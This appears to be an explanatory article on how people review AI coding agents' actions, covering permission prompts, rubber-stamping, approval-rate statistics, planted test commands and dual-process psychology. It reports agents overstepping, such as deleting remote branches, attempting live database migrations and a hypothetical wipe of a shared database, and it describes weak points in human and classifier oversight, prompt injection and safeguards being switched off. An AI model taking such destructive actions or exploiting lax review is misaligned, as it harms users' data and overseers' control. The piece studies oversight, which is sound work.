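# Human review of AI agent actions: when reviewers rubber-stamp and how flagging affects attention

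## How people review what AI agents do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools to take a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and filling in web forms. People review these actions by approving them before they run, watching them as they run, or inspecting the results afterwards. Review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer would notice a harmful action and stop it. Reviewers sometimes check carefully and sometimes approve by routine. Psychologists had studied that difference for decades in pilots, doctors, baggage screeners and computer users before there were AI agents to review.

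Unlike a chatbot, an agent changes things outside the conversation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that breaks a goal into steps, calls external software, carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, alters the world outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. Agents range from those that wait for a person to confirm every action to those that work through the whole task alone.

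### A coding session with sixty prompts

For example, a developer at an online shop might ask a coding agent to add gift cards to the checkout and get the tests passing. The agent first reads about thirty files, which changes nothing and needs no permission. It then edits code, installs a package, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Before each edit or command, the developer must allow or deny the action in a permission prompt. The developer sees about sixty of these prompts in an afternoon, and all but one are for harmless actions.

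Prompt 43 is the exception. A test keeps failing because of leftover records, and the agent proposes to wipe and rebuild the database. The prompt's one-line description is "Reset local test database", but the command takes the database's address from a settings file that points to a server the whole team uses, so it would also delete colleagues' data.

This session is invented, but similar things happen. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. The company's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another that attempted migrations (structural changes) on a live production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning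 that the model took initiative in a way the user had not intended. The reset at prompt 43 is closer to what the company calls an honest mistake, where an agent assumes that a shared resource is a test one. Anthropic also lists two other causes: prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

In review, an action counts as harmful if the user would have refused it had they known its effects. This depends on the circumstances as well as the wording of the command, so a reset that would be harmful elsewhere is routine on a scratch copy.

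### Four forms of review

A person can step in before the agent starts, before each action, during the run, or after the work is finished. Early on, everything is still reversible, but the reviewer has little to examine because the agent has not yet decided most of what it will do.

In plan approval, the agent writes out its intended steps in ordinary language, and the developer accepts, changes or rejects them. Nothing has run yet, so there is nothing to undo. This is a good time to catch a wrong approach, such as storing gift-card balances in the customer's browser, where the customer could alter them. Plan approval does not help with prompt 43, because the plan doesn't include the reset. The agent proposes it only hours later, after a test has failed.

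At each of the sixty prompts, the developer approves or refuses a single action. The screen shows one command or one edit, perhaps with a short description, and the agent waits. Earlier actions have already had their effects, but refusing this one prevents it completely. The drawback is that the developer sees little context. At prompt 43, the address that would show whether to approve the action is in another file, which the developer would have to open.

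Products also differ in how they let reviewers respond. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) survey several in a report on agent risk that accompanies *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to the person, who can change the details of an action before it runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject an action. With an edit option, the developer could correct the address and let the reset go ahead. Singapore's governance framework, which the report also describes, calls for human approval at high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and any boundary the user has set. By that standard, the agent should ask for approval before the wipe but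 not before most of the other fifty-nine actions.

Someone who watches a run sees the actions as they happen and can stop the agent, but can't prevent what it has already done. There is plenty of time to step in during an afternoon of edits, but wiping a small database may take only two seconds. Operator has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Measurements by Anthropic, cited by Bengio and colleagues, suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users seem to have moved from approving single actions to watching, but it is unclear whether their extra interruptions stop more harmful actions.

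Reviewers can see the most when they inspect the finished work. The developer can try out the new checkout and read the diff, the line-by-line list of changes that a version control system produces. The developer can also read the trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasoning. Bad edits are easy to reverse at this stage because version control keeps the old files. Anthropic mentions this when it explains why one mode of Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without checking them. The diff does not show the wipe, because the wipe altered no file in the project. A reviewer could find it among the ninety-odd steps in the trace, but by then recovery depends on whether anyone kept a backup.

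In practice, most arrangements combine these forms of review. Bengio and colleagues argue that people cannot approve every action when agents take long sequences of them, and that how much people intervene should depend on how risky and reversible each action is.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whatever the form of review, the action is either harmful or harmless, and the reviewer either stops it or allows it. (For finished work, "stops" means notices and reverses.) That gives four outcomes:

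| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | hit | miss |
| **Harmless action** | false alarm | correct approval |

The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. Engineers often report the false-negative rate instead, which is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer misses, or one minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. Prevalence is the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, which in the coding session is one in sixty, or 1.7%.

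When prevalence is this low, plain accuracy is nearly useless as a measure. A developer who allowed every action would decide correctly 59 times out of 60 and still lose the team's data, but their hit rate would be zero. The hit rate is also inadequate alone, because a developer who refused every action would score 100% and get no gift cards.

Psychologists met the same difficulty in the 1950s with tasks such as picking out a faint radar echo, and they built signal detection theory to deal with it. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells harmful from harmless, from the criterion, which is how readily the reviewer says no. Suppose that every action gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Harmless actions mostly give weak impressions and harmful ones stronger impressions, with some overlap, so that the two groups form two bell curves of equal width along one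 scale. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the reviewer refuses. Both follow from the two rates:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(93.3%) is 1.5 and z(6.7%) is −1.5. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of action apart at all. A positive c means a lenient reviewer, who seldom says no, and a negative c means a strict one. Three imaginary reviewers show how the two quantities come apart:

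| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50.0% | 6.7% | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| Strict | 93.3% | 50.0% | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Better informed | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0 | 0 |

The strict reviewer catches far more harmful actions than the lenient one only because they refuse more often; they are no better at recognising harm. They also refuse about thirty harmless actions per session, compared with the lenient reviewer's four. Achieving the results in the bottom row would require better evidence, such as a prompt that displays the database's actual address, or a reviewer with the time and inclination to look it up. Telling people to be more suspicious moves the criterion, but it raises sensitivity only if it leads them to examine more evidence.

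How strict the reviewer's criterion should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A needless refusal delays the developer by about a minute, while the wrong approval at prompt 43 could delay the team by a week, which is a reason to be strict. Low prevalence is a reason to be more lenient, because nearly every refusal will block a harmless action. Even the better-informed reviewer would refuse about four harmless actions for each harmful one.

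The same arithmetic applies when software makes the decision. Anthropic tested an automated stand-in for the human approver. A fast first pass missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second look at whatever the first pass had blocked changed those rates to 17% and 0.4%. More misses and fewer false alarms suggest a more lenient criterion, but the formula also gives a higher d′ for the full process (roughly 3.6) than for the fast pass (roughly 2.9), so the second look seems to have improved sensitivity as well. The miss rates are based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the difference could be smaller than it looks.

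### Complacency and automation bias

Long before coding agents existed, researchers studying how people work with machines had named two problems with human oversight of automated systems. Complacency is monitoring a system too little because it has been reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

In the coding session, complacency and automation bias can both lead a developer to approve the same action. A complacent developer, after forty-two harmless prompts, approves the forty-third without opening the settings file, so they never see that it contains the address of the team's server. A developer with automation bias opens the file and sees the address, but gives it too little weight and still accepts the description "local test database".

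In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who answers email while an agent works fits this description. They describe two kinds of error that automation bias produces when an aid is imperfect: omission errors, where the person overlooks a problem because the aid did not point it out, and commission errors, where the person acts on wrong advice. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in each.

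Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, connects automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice, so an omission that Parasuraman and Manzey would call automation bias counts as complacency. Their experiment concerned the first failure after a run of correct operation, and a developer at prompt 43 is in the same position. The distinction is even harder to apply to agents because a permission prompt carries an implied recommendation to approve. The prompt for the wipe is therefore both wrong advice (the database is not local) and a missing warning (nothing mentions the team's data).

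In signal-detection terms, complacency should mainly reduce sensitivity, because the reviewer decides on less evidence. Automation bias may act more like a lenient criterion, because the agent implicitly recommends approving every action it proposes. This mapping is rough, and an observer cannot tell from a single wrong approval which of the two caused it.

Bengio and colleagues favour graduated autonomy, in which approval requirements loosen as an agent proves reliable. This is a sensible way to allocate human attention, but an agent's good record breeds complacency in the people who still review it.

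The EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems enable their human overseers to override them, stop them and remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I (EUR-Lex). Nannini and colleagues place coding agents under transparency and cyber-resilience rules instead.

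## What rubber-stamping is and how to detect it

Rubber-stamping is approving an action that the reviewer would have approved even if it had been harmful. A correct approval can therefore still be a rubber stamp. At prompt 42 of the coding session, for example, the developer approves a harmless command, and nothing goes wrong. The developer's review offered protection only if they would have rejected a harmful command in its place. All fifty-nine harmless approvals in the session could be rubber stamps.

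A reviewer who only rubber-stamps refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often. In signal-detection terms, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so d′ is zero. Usually both rates are zero because the reviewer approves everything. A reviewer who refuses every thirtieth prompt out of irritation is no better a safeguard, because those refusals don't depend on whether the action is harmful.

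### Four approvals

A fast approval can still be a real check. Suppose the agent asks to run the project's tests with a command that the developer has typed several hundred times, and the developer approves it in half a second. If an unfamiliar command would have stopped them, they have checked this one by recognising it. That check fails when the same command can have different effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents handle file systems, points out that a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A developer who approves it on sight has checked the command but rubber-stamped the script, and would let a malicious one through.

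Now suppose the developer copies the project to an isolated machine with no network access and no passwords on it, and then approves everything. These approvals are rubber stamps, because the developer would have approved any action. The developer considered the risk when isolating the project, but the clicks add no protection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found people who work like this in interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Three interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent runs in a sandbox, and 82% of the survey respondents who answered the permission questions were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment. This is fine as long as nobody counts the clicks as review and the sandbox has no holes, such as a settings file that still points to the team's server.

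A careful check that fails is harder to classify. At prompt 43, the developer opens a settings file to look up the database's address. The project has two such files, and the developer opens the one that the command does not use, sees a local address and approves. The developer would have refused if that file had shown the team's address, so the approval depended on evidence and was not a rubber stamp, even though the developer missed the harm. The definition's comparison therefore has to cover the range of harmful actions that could have appeared at that prompt. If it covered only the action that did appear, every miss would count as a rubber stamp and the term would be useless.

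However, a reviewer can make an effort and still rubber-stamp. Suppose a developer carefully reads the agent's description, "Reset local test database", three times and looks at nothing else. The developer would approve any command with that description, including one that wipes the team's data, so the review can't prevent that harm.

Approving a prompt without reading it is the simplest form of rubber-stamping. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. If the developer does this at prompt 42, the approval is a rubber stamp even though the command was safe.

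A regulator cannot inspect what a reviewer would have done, so the legal test is based on the process. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes between a person who can really influence a decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, and one who merely applies the system's output. The guidance describes a hiring manager whose software scores candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as rubber-stamped, and therefore as fully automated decisions in law.

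The counterfactual definition gives the same answer if a glance would never have led the manager to rescue a strong candidate with a wrong score. The two tests could disagree about the developer who reads the description three times, because that developer has the authority the ICO requires and is clearly considering something. Both tests apply to a single decision rather than to a person, since the same manager may review the green candidates properly.

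The easiest way to find out how people review is to ask them. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, with some overlap between the answers. A third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review.

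Wu and colleagues found little sign that people who read the agent's code carefully were also stricter about its actions. Among the careful code readers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 67% of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the gap remained after adjusting for how much people used agents.

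Answers like these show that many reviewers do not look closely, but they don't measure how many approvals are rubber stamps. Someone who approves a command "without close review" may have recognised it as a test command or may have clicked without reading it. Reviewers also cannot report skipping things they didn't notice they had skipped.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Companies that make agents have something that looks more objective, the share of prompts that users approve. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. Three imaginary reviewers each refuse 30 prompts:

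| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Middling | 15 | 15 | 97% | 50% |
| Refuses at random | about 1 | about 29 | 97% | 3% |

The random reviewer refuses 3% of everything, and 3% of 30 is 0.9, so on average they catch about one harmful action. There is a 40% chance that they catch none. Nothing in the approval rate separates this person from the perfect reviewer. The general formula shows why:

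approval rate = 1 − [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the prevalence, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The approval rate alone is not enough to determine all three.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an often-quoted figure that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex. The rate is weak evidence for this, though many users may well do so. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9%, and users who approve 97% would be refusing too many.

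People also refuse agent actions for reasons other than danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent works, two-thirds named a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and only a third named a risky or destructive command. Anthropic's more telling comparison is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they are evidently willing to refuse some things.

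A reviewer can approve nearly everything in ordinary work and still stop most of what it should stop, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode in which a second agent decides whether a proposed action may run outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that this reviewer approves 99.1% of such requests in OpenAI's own traffic, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. Yet it denied 90.3% of a set of invented cases in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security or permanently deleting something. The two figures come from different sets of actions, and the first is higher partly because it covers requests that users had already approved.

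Approval rates also leave out commands that run without a prompt. Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let every command of a given form run without asking. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer). Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic counts as nearly the same thing because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% of users had at some time switched permission checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

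Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of the agent with its safeguards disabled.

A settings file doesn't show whether a user added an allow-rule after deciding the agent could be trusted with that action or just to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users with some of both motives, who accept the risk because the alternative is hundreds of prompts a session. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only have been tired.

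### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Researchers can test whether a reviewer would reject a harmful action by showing them one and recording their response. Anthropic did this through a research vendor that recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

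The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier behind auto mode, its automated substitute for the human approver, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Those two numbers and the totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

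| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company runs the classifier and also asks a person to approve every action in every session, with no help beyond the prompt itself. An action goes ahead only if both allow it. Together they stop 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, which raises the hit rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

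People refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those that it missed. They caught six of its 116 misses, whereas they would have caught about sixteen if their catches had been spread evenly. Six catches are weak evidence, but they suggest that some commands were hard for both people and the classifier. That overlap would make human review less useful as a second check, because a second reviewer helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's.

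These numbers may not carry over fully to developers at work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A command that deletes everything is much less alarming in a stranger's practice environment than in one's own project, and approving it there may even be reasonable. Some of the 910 approvals could therefore come from people who read the command and didn't mind what it would do, which would not be rubber-stamping in the ordinary sense. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, and a vendor's test environment is presumably even less like work. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

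The testers' skill is also uncertain. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but paid developers in the caption of its chart. Willison (2026) describes the chart in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog.

Each tester saw only one planted command, which gives an average accurate to within about two percentage points but almost no information about individuals. The 13.6% average could come from one tester in seven reading every prompt and the rest reading none, or from every tester reading one prompt in seven. Those two cases would need different remedies. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people at different points in a session, rather than tracking the same people over time. If people who approved prompts quickly tended to see more of them, they would account for part of the drop. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized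 where in a session the command appeared.

The missing false-alarm rates are the most serious gap. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this comparison. Anthropic's earlier figure of 0.4% wrongly blocked makes it unlikely that overblocking explains the classifier's score, though that figure comes from other traffic and from before the company strengthened the classifier. There is no such figure for the testers. If they refused harmless prompts as often as ordinary users refuse prompts, about 3% of the time, their sensitivity (d′) would be roughly 0.8 overall, falling from 0.9 early in a session to 0.2, close to guessing, after fifty prompts. But the 3% comes from other people doing other work. If the testers' false alarms fell along with their hits, their criterion may have shifted while their sensitivity stayed the same.

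Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in a post announcing that product as the default. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but he points to the 11% the classifier let through and wants more independent confirmation, above all of Anthropic's claims about attacks through planted instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic had reported earlier, partly because the classifier does not check file edits. Anthropic does not claim that the classifier beats careful people. In its earlier post it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and in the August post it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems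 themselves.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, which avoids the artificial setting. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage falls even if it is no safer.

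Even so, the classifier's lead over the testers looks fairly secure. The testers would have needed to catch more than six times as many commands to match it, and a more realistic setting alone seems unlikely to close that gap. But the 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the hit rate of developers in general.

### Measuring review in everyday work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several signs that a company could track in its records to see how well its reviewers are doing, without hiring a thousand testers each time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar list, including approvals per hour, time spent on each item and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

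Review time is the easiest signal to collect. It is most informative when it is very short, since nobody can open and read a settings file in a third of a second. A long review time is less informative because the developer may have stepped away. In between, careful and careless reviews can take the same amount of time. Wu and colleagues had this problem when they screened their own survey for careless answers. Completion times from one recruitment channel fell into two groups, and they excluded every response from that channel that took under 13 minutes. A response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group, so any cut-off near that point would misclassify some people.

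Comparing a reviewer's review times with their own times on other actions works better than a fixed cut-off. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't grow when the actions become more complex. Someone who spends two seconds on a file edit and two seconds on a forty-line database script is probably not reading the script. This is only a hint, because two seconds may be enough for a script the reviewer wrote last week.

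The override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that the reviewer rejects, is 100% minus the approval rate, so it has the same defect. Tracking it over time helps a little, but a falling rate may mean either that the reviewer has stopped disagreeing or that the agent has improved. Telling which requires a measure of the agent's errors from outside the review records. The reasons for overrides are more informative than the count. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, recommends logging each override with its reason. A rejection explained as "Wrong database" is evidence that the reviewer notices danger, unlike one explained as "I prefer the other library".

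Mitchell and colleagues also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. In the coding session, this record would show whether the developer opened the settings file before approving the reset. This measure is closer to the definition of rubber-stamping than timing is, because a reviewer who looks only at the prompt cannot react to a danger that the prompt leaves out. But it doesn't show whether the reviewer looked at the right thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who ran tests and inspected an agent's output yet never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and whose confidence did not indicate whether they had found it. The measure can also unfairly count against an expert who doesn't open the file because they already know the address.

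Planted test actions come closest to measuring rubber-stamping directly, because they replace a harmless action with a harmful one and record how the reviewer responds. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries. The ICO suggests a version called mystery shopping, in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information, to test whether their input is meaningful.

The score on such a test depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot as well as on the reviewer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Their catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for ratings that were two points out to 41% for three points and 55% for four. A company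 could nearly double the same reviewers' catch rate by planting larger errors. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, so its testers would probably have caught even fewer subtle ones.

*EduPanel* also reports its false-alarm rate, as any planted test should. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they often recognised an error and did nothing about it, which is a reason to measure more than detection. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an evaluation of human oversight should also measure the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort it took and how well things recovered, none of which can be inferred from the presence of an approval button.

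Measuring one reviewer's hit rate to within ten percentage points can take around a hundred planted actions. At one per afternoon, that is about five months of work, and the reviewer's performance may have changed by then. Pooling a whole team's results is quicker but doesn't show who needs help. Planting one harmful action among sixty prompts also doubles the number of harmful actions in the coding session, and people may look harder when there is more to find. An audit avoids this problem by having a second person re-examine a sample of real approvals, with plenty of time, and count what the first reviewer missed. But when harmful actions are rare the sample has to be large, and the auditor finds them only after they have happened.

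All of these records are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer who collects them to improve oversight can later use them to judge performance. Goodhart's law then applies: a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim for it. A developer whose review times go to a manager can wait ten seconds before each click. One whose manager wants more overrides can refuse a few harmless actions, like the random reviewer in the table, without improving safety. Developers can also open files without reading them to raise their count of information requests. Results on planted actions are harder to fake, as long as the company counts false alarms and the actions resemble real ones closely enough that reviewers don't learn to spot them.

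Training can also teach a model to exploit weak review, because developers often use people's approvals as a signal of what the model did well. Mitchell and colleagues worry that when tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next reviewer less likely to look. They describe this feedback loop as possible, not as something they have observed. They suggest that a reviewer who misses a canary should get a break, a change of task or some retraining. A reviewer who expects a rest after a miss has less reason to cheat than one who expects a bad appraisal.

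## The dual-process account: fast approval and deliberate checking

Planted commands can be used to measure how often reviewers let harmful actions through, but not why they do. Most explanations start from dual-process theory, the idea in psychology that people have a quick, nearly effortless way of thinking and a slow, demanding one. On this view, reviewers use quick thinking when they rubber-stamp and slow thinking when they catch faults. The theory appeals to designers because it suggests they could fix the problem by finding out what triggers slow thinking and building it into the prompt.

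Dual-process theory has many versions, and critics have attacked most of them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) reply to those critics with a careful version.

### Two types of processing

Evans and Stanovich define Type 1 processing by its autonomy. It starts as soon as something triggers it, whether or not the person wants it to, and it uses little working memory, the limited mental workspace in which people hold and manipulate information. It includes some emotional reactions, as well as skills that people have practised until they are automatic. Type 2 processing needs working memory and involves what Evans and Stanovich call cognitive decoupling, which means keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one. A developer does this when wondering what a command would delete if the database were not local. In review, deliberate checking means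 using Type 2 processing to examine an action before deciding whether to approve it.

Evans and Stanovich hold that Type 1 thinking is commonly fast, unconscious and prone to bias, and Type 2 thinking slow, conscious and correct, but that either type can occur without these features. Older lists included them among the many features that were supposed to distinguish the two types. Type 2 thinking can be quick and casual, so a fast approval does not prove that the reviewer used Type 1 thinking. Type 1 thinking can also be right, as when a developer recognises a familiar test command in half a second. Evans and Stanovich have also dropped the popular labels System 1 and System 2, because the labels suggest two systems in the brain, whereas Type 1 processes come from many.

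Theorists disagree about how the two types combine. In one family of models, both types run in parallel and any conflict between their answers is resolved at the end. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast answer would then always have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use on every decision. They prefer a default-interventionist model, in which Type 1 processing produces an answer that stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes.

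The model can be applied to prompt 43 of the coding session. A test has just failed, and the prompt reads "Reset local test database". The developer has already approved forty-two prompts, and this one fits what they expect to happen next, so they feel inclined to approve it before thinking about it. The inclination feels right and nothing on the screen conflicts with it, so they click to approve. If something had made them pause, they might have asked where the command gets the database's address, opened the settings file and refused.

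As an explanation of rubber-stamping, the account needs four premises:

1. Routine, fluently worded requests produce a default response, which is to approve.
2. The default stands unless something interrupts it.
3. Certain cues interrupt it: a conflict between pieces of information, a weak feeling that the answer is right, high stakes, or a forced pause.
4. Once interrupted, the reviewer deliberates and finds the fault.

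Evans and Stanovich wrote about reasoning in general, not permission prompts, so evidence for their theory supports these premises only to the extent that approving an action resembles the tasks in their experiments. The claim that deliberation finds the fault is separate, because people can check carefully and still miss an error.

### Where the default comes from

People readily accept what sounds right. In experiments from 1983 that Evans and Stanovich describe, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. One argument ran: nothing addictive is inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises would still hold if cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world. Even so, 71% of responses to arguments of this kind accepted them as valid. The full set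 of acceptance rates was:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

Psychologists call this belief bias. People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but by only 18 points when it was believable. People may look hard at an argument only if they dislike its conclusion, though researchers still argue about the cause. The description on a permission prompt may have the same effect. "Reset local test database" is such a believable next step that the developer doesn't examine what supports it.

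Evans and Stanovich also use the idea of attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. At prompt 43, a reviewer might ask whether the command sounds normal after a failed test instead of asking what it will delete. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar findings about experienced developers overseeing coding agents, who treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Other studies they cite found that people mistook a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy.

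It is harder to show that the default is a Type 1 response at all. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people form a general view of how competent an AI system is, and then follow it without weighing each suggestion. A developer could form such a view through careful thought, for example by concluding after thirty good prompts that the agent is reliable on this project and deciding to approve the rest. Their later clicks would be as quick as a reflex, but would carry out a deliberate decision. Interrupting this developer will not help much unless the interruption provides new evidence, because they have already thought the matter through.

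However the default arises, its danger depends on who controls the cues. Evans and Stanovich distinguish benign environments, where familiar cues are reliable and nobody exploits them, from hostile ones, where other people learn which cues trigger fast judgements and arrange them to their own advantage, as supermarkets do with their floor space. In ordinary coding, routine wording is a fairly good sign of a routine action. It is less reliable under prompt injection, because the attacker can also ask for an innocuous description. At prompt 43 nobody is trying to deceive the developer, but the description is still wrong, so a fast judgement based on it goes wrong in the same way.

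### Why the default stands

If Type 2 processing overrides defaults, hampering it should leave more of them in place. Experimenters have tested this by rushing people or by making them hold something else in memory while they reason. Under both conditions, participants judged validity less accurately and showed more belief bias. Evans and Stanovich stress the increase in belief bias. If the pressure had merely made the task harder, people would have guessed more, which would have weakened the bias. The increase suggests that people fell back on one particular answer.

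The same test would work on reviewers. Rushed reviewers should approve about half of what they see, harmful or not, if they are guessing, and nearly everything if they default to approval. Anthropic's testers refused less often as a session went on, which looks more like defaulting than guessing. But nobody manipulated their memory load, and fatigue or boredom could produce the same pattern.

Ability alone doesn't seem to trigger Type 2 processing. Evans and Stanovich describe an experiment in which participants of higher cognitive ability resisted belief bias better than others only when the instructions told them to reason logically. Similarly, a developer who knows how to trace a database address can still fail to do it at prompt 43.

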